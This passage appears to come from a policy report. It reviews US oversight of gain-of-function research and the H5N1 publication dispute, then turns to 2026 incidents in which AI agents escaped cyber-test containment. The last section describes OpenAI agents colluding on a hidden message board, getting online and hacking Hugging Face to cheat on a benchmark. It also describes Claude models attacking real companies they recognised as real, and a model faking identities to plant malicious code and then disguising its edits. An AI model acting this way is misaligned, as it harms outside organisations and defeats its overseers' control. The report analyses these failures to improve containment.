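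The best-known dispute over a project that never reached the group concerns the EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus research in Wuhan. Some critics argue that P3CO should have covered it, but NIH reportedly concluded that it did not meet the criteria. An ad hoc committee of NIH scientists considered the project in 2016, during the pause. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, members raised concerns but relied on assumptions instead of checking whether the work needed further safeguards. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group, and its reading of the emails does not settle whether the committee decided wrongly. But the committee's members worked for the agency funding the project, and outsiders learned their reasoning only when the emails came out years later.

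The system also had defenders. In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, called it imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world, and said that it influenced many other governments' approaches. She may well be right about the comparison, but it is stronger evidence that other countries had little oversight than that the American committees caught many risky projects.

### The policy of 2024

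In May 2024 the White House combined the DURC and P3CO rules in a single policy. Researchers would still identify their own covered projects, and institutions would still assess them. Projects involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential would also need a departmental review. President Trump's order halted the policy before it took effect, so there are no results to judge it by.

A two-day meeting in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024 gives some evidence of how the policy would have worked. Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss how to apply it. The participants supported the policy's aims but found the text long, repetitive and vague. One worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules quite differently, and another said that the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". They also complained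 that the policy added administrative work without funding it, and feared that research would move to places it didn't cover.

The organisers invited participants through professional networks, so we cannot tell from the workshop how common these views were. But many of the participants would have had to run the reviews. If they could not tell which projects the policy covered, a virologist filling in the form probably could not either.

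### What the July 2026 policy requires

The July 2026 policy replaced all four of the earlier ones. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules
- disrupting a useful immune response, or the effect of a vaccine
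- making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The ban applies if an experiment aims at one of these seven outcomes, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes closely follow the list of experiments in the 2012 DURC policy. Under that policy, such an experiment triggered a review if it involved one of 15 listed agents, while the ban can make it ineligible for federal money whatever agent it involves.

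Research that could "potentially" have one of these outcomes may go ahead after review. Under the policy, "potential" means that experts would generally expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This improves on P3CO's "reasonably anticipated". But the policy does not define "substantial risk", so the line between banned and reviewable work is unclear.

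Before applying for federal funding, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members, all with enough expertise to judge the work and no conflicts of interest. Another official at the institution certifies under penalty of law that the application is accurate. The funding agency checks these statements and looks for cases that researchers missed. If it is considering funding a project that might meet either definition, it asks for a full risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, according to the text that ASPR published.

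These cases then go to a single board that serves the whole government, the "independent third-party review body". It should give the funding agency its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Agency heads can request a 30-day review for work that is critical to national security or that responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency. The P3CO group could recommend funding for a dangerous experiment if the benefits justified the risk. The new board must instead make sure that the experiment is not "dangerous gain-of-function research", which may require the researchers to change the design.

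Once a reviewed project has funding, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year. If any federally funded work turns out to meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Each year, the board may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their work is not covered. Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The same penalty can apply to someone who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. That may make laboratories more watchful, but it also gives a laboratory that notices a problem late a reason not to report it.

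The government had 90 days to set up the board, until October 18, and agencies had 120 days to issue guidance, until November 17. Another passage in the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, which would move the deadline to January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) used the 120-day deadline and tied the end of the 2025 suspension to both steps. No announcement was widely reported on either date, though agencies may have acted without one. In August, NIH (2026) also proposed extending its laboratory safety rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards, and it took comments until October 19.

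### Would another committee reach the same decision?

The 2026 policy, like the DURC policies, requires a small group of experts at each institution to judge how dangerous a project is. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, tested how much such judgments agree. In 2021 they recruited 18 experts in biological risk and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. One project used insects to spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria. Others aimed to make the drug psilocybin in bacteria, to build proteins from unusual components, and to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches.

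The reviewers read four to eight pages about each project and answered questions adapted from the government's DURC guide. They then rated the risk from 1 to 5 and decided which of eight measures to recommend, ranging from extra training to stopping the project. Between eight and 11 experts assessed each project. On two of the four projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. On average, any two experts agreed on about 60% of the measures, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The experts' risk ratings varied as much as the students' did. The experts' estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

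Two of the eight experts who answered the question wanted to stop the insect project. If a quarter of all experts share that view, the chance that a committee of five includes nobody who holds it is 0.75^5, or 24%. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51%. By the same arithmetic, about one committee in ten would start with a majority for stopping the insect project. So the decision could depend on which university the researchers work at. Discussion may not help a committee that lacks a dissenter, because people who already agree tend to become more certain of their view. Greene and colleagues note anecdotal reports that institutional committees approve nearly every project they review.

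Real committees probably disagree less than this. The reviewers in the study worked alone and could not question the project teams, and the researchers chose borderline cases that the DURC policies would not have required anyone to review. The estimates for committees also rest on the opinions of eight people. Even so, experienced reviewers clearly did not reliably agree with one another.

Even when the experts agreed, they may have missed a risk. They gave the cockroach fungus project an average risk of 1.6, the lowest of the four, and none of them wanted to stop it. But the iGEM organisers regard it as a near miss, because its methods for evading an immune system might work in other pathogens. They added new policies on gain-of-function projects in 2019.

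Some of the remedies Greene and colleagues suggest would take little effort. Committee members could form their own views and share them in full before discussion starts, so that the most senior person does not sway the others. They could also be required to explain what harm they expect and how it would come about, since a score of 3 out of 5 conveys neither. Where experts already agree, a standing rule could replace case-by-case review. The 2026 policy leaves the new board to write its own procedures, so the board could adopt all of these.

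### The critics and the government's answer

Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has long wanted tighter rules, but he thinks the new policy is so uncertain in practice that it could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that other supporters of regulation share his worry that the vague wording will complicate the rules. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

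ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, approved of holding other countries to American standards. He argued that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training at home instead of risking a ban on useful research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

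In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy as the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he also argued in the Wall Street Journal that some research is too risky to pursue, and that researchers, institutions and funders should be accountable for evaluating and reporting the risks. The policy states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and it instructs reviewers in a footnote to weigh the benefits of new treatments against the possible harm.

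These assurances count against Gronvall's claim about the policy's purpose, but they do not remove the uncertainty that troubles Lipsitch. For example, the 2014 pause interrupted work to adapt the MERS virus to mice. That work could count as producing two of the seven outcomes, making the agent more harmful and changing which hosts it infects. But its purpose was to develop a treatment, which the government says it does not want to block. A researcher who reads the policy today cannot tell whether such a project is banned, subject to review or exempt.

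### Faults that outlasted each policy

The wording has changed with every policy, but each has relied on a phrase that people can interpret differently. The 2026 policy abolished the list of viruses because some were missing from it, and its definition of a biological agent now extends to anything that can cause disease in any living organism. A fungus that kills cockroaches therefore qualifies, and making it deadlier achieves the first of the seven outcomes. Only the test of "significant negative societal consequences" might keep such a project out of the ban. The policy gives examples of these consequences, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but no way to estimate whether an experiment could lead to one. Greene and colleagues found that experts disagree about this kind of question.

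Researchers also still make the initial decision about whether their own work needs review. A researcher who answers "potentially" faces two rounds of risk assessment and months of waiting, while a false "no" has no consequences unless someone finds out. The audits are meant to deter false answers, and P3CO had nothing like them. But the policy caps them at 25% of statements and sets no minimum, so a board could comply without auditing any.

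Under P3CO, the funding agency chose which projects to refer for review and then decided whether to follow the advice. GAO did not list this among the framework's shortcomings, because agencies had separate internal committees to make referrals. But NIH's policy did not require its internal committee to check proposals by NIH's own scientists for enhanced pandemic pathogens until September 2022. The 2026 board improves on this. It will receive researchers' statements from every agency, and it must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up, government officials will sit on it, and it only makes recommendations. Its independence will depend on whom the agencies appoint and how often they overrule it.

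Private research remains largely outside the system. In 2016 the NSABB urged the government to find ways to oversee the most worrying experiments regardless of who paid for them. As of 2026, an institution that takes federal life-science money must examine all its biological research and report privately funded cases to its main federal funder each year. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, though refusing may count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, whoever funds it. The White House acknowledges that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at every American organisation would take an act of Congress, and has asked a group of agencies to explore the options.

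## Did withholding dangerous virology results work?

Review committees try to change or stop an experiment before it produces something dangerous. If they miss one, the authors and journal editors decide whether to publish everything, the conclusions without the methods, or nothing. In the H5N1 dispute, the US government asked them to leave out the methods. It dropped the request within four months, partly because it had no way to get the missing details to the people who needed them. The dispute is therefore poor evidence on whether secrecy protects anyone, but it shows that a government needs a way to share withheld details before it asks for secrecy.

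### Two dangerous results that journals published in full

In 2001, researchers studying fertility as a way to control pests came across changes to the mousepox virus that made vaccination useless in mice. Others feared that similar changes to smallpox, a close relative, would defeat the human vaccine. The paper appeared in full. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* uses the case to show how hard it is to spot dangerous results at the funding stage, since nobody had expected this one. It also says the 2012 policy on dual-use research would probably have missed the work, because mousepox was not on the policy's list.

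Researchers deliberately reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus in 2005, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice before publication. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) records that the board read two manuscripts that September and concluded that the journals should publish them openly. Under the board's later guidance, reviewers should weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks and recommend complete secrecy only in very rare cases, where the possible harm is so great and so easy to bring about that no benefit could justify publication.

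In 2003, while the government was considering new legislation or regulation, many journal editors also agreed voluntarily to screen papers for their weapons potential and to reject some if necessary. Under a long-standing presidential directive, the US government leaves basic research unrestricted unless it classifies the work, which puts it out of reach of nearly everyone. Neither the editors nor the government had set up anything between unrestricted release and classification.

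### Publishing the warning without the recipe

On December 20, 2011, the government announced that it had asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods and other key details out of the two H5N1 papers. NSABB had unanimously recommended this. In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members wrote that they had found a risk of "unusually high magnitude". They feared the details would help some person, organisation or government make a similar virus.

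The board supported telling the public that H5N1 could spread between mammals, but thought the list of mutations could be left out. The finding alone was enough for governments to know they should prepare. The board also asked the authors to say more about the benefits of the work and the precautions they had taken. The members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and admitted that setting a precedent might do harm.

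The request had no legal force because the health department had no authority over journals. The department had already failed once to talk a journal out of publishing a paper that raised security concerns. The two journals responded cautiously but suggested that they might go along, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). In a statement quoted in Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, *Science* said its response would depend heavily on a written, transparent government plan for giving the omitted information to every responsible scientist who asked for it. Both journals held the papers back while the discussion went on.

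### Why the government could not share the details selectively

The government had promised such a plan, and officials began work on it. They needed to decide who qualified, who would judge the applications, how to send the material securely, and how to stop recipients from passing it on. They also needed an organisation to store the information for years and vet researchers who entered the field later. All of this was possible. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the government already vets scientists who want to handle the most dangerous pathogens, and could have built on that system. But it had not done so by the time the two papers were finished.

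Some of the legal obstacles came from rules meant to protect security. Research that scientists ordinarily publish is exempt from US export controls, but it loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. The researchers may then need a licence to share technical information abroad, or even with a foreign colleague in the same American laboratory, and a violation can lead to fines or prison. Some universities refuse any grant that comes with such a review. A government that tries to check papers before publication may therefore make ordinary collaboration legally risky and drive good laboratories away from the subject.

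The Dutch government also demanded that Fouchier obtain an export licence. A licence requirement is stronger than NSABB's advice because officials can refuse the licence. But it binds only people under that country's law, and this research crossed borders. Kawaoka had sent work done in Wisconsin to a British journal, and Fouchier had sent work done in Rotterdam to an American one.

The virus samples had also come through an international network run by WHO. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's members had adopted a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Some of the countries that supplied viruses might have seen an American decision to withhold the results as a breach of that agreement, and sent fewer samples. Surveillance of H5N1 depended on those samples, so withholding the results could have weakened defences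 against the virus.

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012, to decide what to do with the papers. They included people directly involved in the research or its oversight and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the complete and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was unworkable for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the data. They preferred full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety and security.

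One of the group's reasons for preferring openness was that the redaction might not hide much. The researchers had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group's general preference for openness is less persuasive, because many of those invited had a stake in the work and the organisers had set aside the wider social questions. But its practical objections did not depend on who attended. The group agreed that a restricted channel for sharing the details might be needed in future, but none was available at the time.

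### The votes of March 2012

NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of both papers. It now recommended unanimously that Kawaoka's appear in full, and voted 12 to 6 to release the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarification. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning on each side.

The main disagreement was over what Fouchier had made. He had clarified that his virus spread between ferrets in droplets but killed them only when researchers put a dose directly into the nose or windpipe. The majority took this to mean that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. They concluded that nobody could quickly turn the paper into a weapon, and asked that the final version include nothing that would change this. The minority noted that the modified virus seemed as harmful as the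 natural strain it came from, which was known to be deadly in people. They considered the paper "immediately and directly enabling".

The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority had seen new, unpublished information about how H5N1 was evolving in the field, and thought that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect health. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve through different mutations, so focusing too much on the laboratory ones could distract from those that mattered. They also argued that surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

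Outsiders cannot fully judge the decision, because some of the new information was confidential and NSABB also received a classified security briefing. The board did not say how much weight it gave each consideration. One dissenter wrote to NIH that a flawed process had produced flawed decisions, and NIH replied. The board acknowledged in its November 2012 draft that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

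The lack of a channel for sharing the details with health agencies probably mattered as well. Board members asked about it at the March meeting and learned that officials were still looking for one. The redaction proposed in December, which was meant to keep the details only from the public, would now have kept them from almost everyone, and that is much harder to defend. Even so, the members who voted for publication urged the government to build a channel quickly, because they expected other results that nobody should publish openly.

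The health department accepted the new advice in April. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quoted *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, as saying, "We at Nature are delighted." Both journals published the studies, and Fouchier's paper appeared in *Science* in June 2012, six months after the government's request. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors then said they would not consider removing key details from any future paper or showing them only to selected readers. The editors of *Science* instead supported an international system for sharing sensitive details with people who needed them.

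### How the arguments for and against secrecy hold up

People who want full publication argue that defenders need the details. This was partly true of H5N1. Each of the five mutations Fouchier's team identified had already turned up separately in natural viruses, so a laboratory that knew the list could watch for all five together. But Kawaoka himself suggested that surveillance should look for dangerous traits rather than particular mutations, which makes the exact list less valuable. The argument is also stronger for giving the details to surveillance laboratories and vaccine developers than for giving them to everyone. In 2012 it became an argument for full publication because there was no way to share the details with only those laboratories and developers.

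The H5N1 experiments also give some support to the claim that others will rediscover a withheld result. Two teams had independently made the virus spread between ferrets at about the same time, by different methods and with different mutations, so a third team could presumably have done it too. But the Congressional Research Service noted that a published method may let people copy an experiment they lack the skill to devise. Redaction could still hinder these people, though they would need considerable skill even with the full paper. If other laboratories take several years to rediscover a method, withholding it also gives researchers time to develop a vaccine or treatment.

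Removing the methods from a paper cannot hide the fact that the result is possible. In 2018 Canadian researchers published, over objections, their synthesis of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cited a news report on the work as evidence that synthesising a pathogen now costs less than $100,000. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from one virus and one expert team, but it shows that the success and the price were what spread furthest. Both would have reached the same readers if the journal had cut the entire method, so anyone who thought that news too dangerous would have had to stop the experiment or keep its existence secret.

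Publication cannot be undone, but an editor can release a withheld detail later, so there is good reason to wait when the facts are unclear. The delay in 2012 was useful because it brought out Fouchier's clarification and gave both authors time to revise their papers. The board's November draft suggested a more specific use for delay, holding a result until countermeasures are available. Scientists can also act without waiting for a government, as they did in 2013 when they withheld a detail from reports on a botulinum toxin.

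But results are hard to keep secret because scientists discuss unpublished work at seminars and conferences. Many people may already know a result by the time officials decide it is sensitive. Delay can also do irreversible harm if the natural virus changes in the meantime. The minority on NSABB thought this risk was small because surveillance could not yet use the data. There is no sign that the six-month delay did any harm, but H5N1 did not start a pandemic during those months, so the risk was never tested.

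Almost everyone involved agreed that the manuscript stage was too late. NIH did not realise that the H5N1 results could be misused until the researchers submitted their papers. By then two laboratories already had the viruses, and no editor's decision could affect the chance of an accident there. NSABB had been saying for years that funders and institutions should look for such problems early. When NIH did so under the 2012 policy, it found 785 projects on the listed pathogens and designated ten of them as dual-use research of concern, seven involving flu. NIH could clearly have searched this small part of its portfolio before the papers were written.

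The mousepox result shows that early review cannot fully replace a check before publication. A funder could have caught that problem only by asking about results while the work was under way. If nobody asks, the editor may be the first outsider to see an unexpected, dangerous result. Editors therefore still need a procedure for such papers, and somewhere to send the details if they decide not to print them.

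### What authors and journals must do now

The US policy of July 2026 makes researchers think about publication much earlier. The risk-reduction plan it requires before funding can include telling a journal about the work before submitting a paper. The policy also counts an information hazard among the "significant negative societal consequences" that can bring an experiment under the funding ban. In principle, a project could lose its funding because of what other people would learn from it, even if the organism never left the laboratory.

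The policy requires much less at the publication stage. Authors must describe their precautions, any limits on information that came with the funding, and whether their institution's committee reviewed the work, but only if a journal advises them to identify such research in their cover letters. ASPR's published text says only that journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure, and that editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. The policy does not create the restricted channel that NSABB called urgent in 2012, so an editor who receives a paper like Fouchier's today may know more about its history but still has no official system for sharing part of it.

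The policy exempts most purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents. This may make sense for laboratory safety, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but it makes less sense for publication, because such a project produces only information. The White House has asked a group of agencies to monitor such work.

Some scientists now want journals to judge how safely researchers carried out an experiment as well as what readers could do with the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a study in *Cell* of HKU5-CoV-2, a bat coronavirus that can infect human cells and belongs to the same subgroup as the virus that causes MERS. The virologists Ian Lipkin and Ralph Baric objected in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Recent virus research should raise alarm* (2025), first published in the New York Times. After finding that the virus could probably infect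 human cells, the team had experimented with the live virus in a laboratory described as "BSL-2 plus". That label has no standard definition, and Lipkin and Baric considered the precautions inadequate for a potentially dangerous respiratory virus.

Lipkin and Baric objected that the national standards for such work were too low and that other countries had no power to raise them. They did not claim that the researchers had broken any rules. A local committee had apparently approved the work, and it met the national standards. The two wanted WHO to set clear rules, funders to require proof that researchers follow them, and journals to apply similar standards to the papers they accept. A spokesperson for *Cell* defended the paper, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation that the researchers had followed the usual process for choosing precautions, which Lipkin and Baric had described, and had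 not violated the journal's policies.

The virus may not have been very dangerous. An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre said that it seemed to bind to human cells more weakly than the COVID-19 virus and was not an immediate threat. But the team had to choose the laboratory before it began, when it could not have been sure of that.

Refusing such a paper would have come too late to make the experiment safer, and it would have kept a useful warning from other virologists. The case for refusing is that it could make later experiments safer. Scientists need publications, so a leading journal can influence laboratories even in countries where American funding rules don't apply. Other journals would have to apply the same standard, since a rejected author can submit elsewhere. Refusal would also work better if journals announced the standard in advance, so that researchers knew which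 kind of laboratory they needed before growing the virus.

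## How have dangerous AI tests escaped, and how should they be contained?

The dispute over the bat coronavirus was about which biosafety level the work needed. BSL-1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and requires little beyond good laboratory habits. BSL-2, for moderate hazards such as salmonella, adds restricted access and enclosed cabinets for work that could release droplets into the air. BSL-3 is for agents that cause serious disease when people breathe them in, such as tuberculosis bacteria. Staff enter through two sets of doors, and fans keep air flowing into the laboratory so that it doesn't drift into the corridor. BSL-4 is for agents like the Marburg virus, which are often fatal and have no proven treatment. Staff there wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the agent inside sealed cabinets. The level depends on the planned procedures as well as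 the organism.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic borrowed this idea in September 2023 for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), part of its policy on training and releasing more capable models. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed some ability to act on their own. Anthropic left higher levels to define later. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed it.

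ASL-3 has a security standard, which makes a model's weights harder to steal, and a deployment standard, which limits the model's misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both mainly concern what people might do with the model. A biosafety level also protects outsiders from the experiment itself. ASL-3 had no obvious equivalent protection against a model that attacks someone during a test.

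Anthropic's policy now also requires regular risk reports. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) examines particular threats, beginning with sabotage by a model. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets out new containment rules after that summer's incidents, does not mention the levels.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. One test, ExploitGym, was for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.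 According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in was mainly the work of a research model that the company had never planned to release and that was comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol.

The behaviour had started in training two months earlier. On May 12 an agent left a note in shared internal software asking other agents for a missing file, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using their improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

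On July 4 the agents overloaded the shared software and caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its security team closed one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the message board. The hacking tests then restarted. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although colleagues had seen it more than a month earlier. By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the board and were back online.

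Over the following days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. From July 13 they turned back to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on July 21.

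The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but some had read online that the scoring program checked how a model found its answer, so they kept looking for a way to pass this check. OpenAI's version of the program did not include it, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

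Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Some described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning and stopped. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but went ahead after an agent with no authority to approve anything posted "GO" on the board.

### What OpenAI and outsiders made of it

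According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, where alignment means whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. OpenAI's training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and its models rarely gave up on impossible tasks. OpenAI also acknowledged that it ran these tests without some of its best safeguards. In a later experiment, using the instructions and controlling software from the public version of ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. The company already had programs that scan models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

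OpenAI had tools that could probably have prevented much of the damage. It used them to protect customers and watch many of its training runs, but not on a test that pushed models to attack things. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI staff did not notice the agents' collusion for weeks. The company's fuller account later that month is worse in one respect, because it revealed that some staff had noticed but the information had not reached the people who needed it.

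Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. One of the three, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last we will get.

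But OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was the right week for studying the agents, but it excluded the sighting in May, the alert in June, the start of the response to the outage and the six days before OpenAI realized what had happened. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account, but the public still depends mostly on OpenAI to learn how its staff handled the warnings. An independent investigator would be most useful for examining that part.

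### An open connection at Anthropic's contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, the models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three separate incidents, all in environments built by Irregular, a company that makes and runs such tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either knowing.

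In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database. In each run it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

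The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, halted all its hacking tests that day and notified the affected organisations on July 27. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The first search missed a set of transcripts. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Irregular told Axios in July that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

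Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed considerably between July and September. At first it presented them as mainly operational failures, saying that Claude had attacked real systems because it had been misled into treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic based this largely on what the models had written in their reasoning, and later admitted that it should not have used that evidence to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

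By then, Anthropic's researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and edited the evidence the models saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote more about possible harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, whose decision to stop had given the company "cautious optimism" in July, kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 was far less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

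Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four. Both claims seem right. The open connection explains how Claude reached those companies, and the experiments explain why it didn't stop once there were good reasons to. The September account is much better supported than the July one because Anthropic tested the models' stated reasons instead of accepting them.

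METR agreed to investigate these incidents too, on broader terms than at OpenAI. The investigation would initially last eight weeks, METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff were free to share confidential information.

### A test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. It had given agents internet access to measure what they could do with the resources a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, or otherwise outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's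 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases this had depended on people's vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

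On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down every run within an hour. The institute said that open internet access had been a reasonable risk with weaker models, but acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider.

*An AI agent faked identities to plant malware* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more incidents on the day AISI published its findings, including one in which a model broke into a real website. In September, AISI also listed a Meta case among the recent incidents, citing a news report that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped a test environment, faked results or acted against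 their users' intentions. This count covers a much wider category than containment failures.

In October Anthropic reported milder cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around access restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact as minimal, though some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In response, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Some of these actions occurred in ordinary internal use, which rules about hacking tests would not have covered.

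### What went wrong in each case

The three best-documented failures had quite different immediate causes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Forbidden, but models found a way | Forbidden, but left open by mistake | Allowed |
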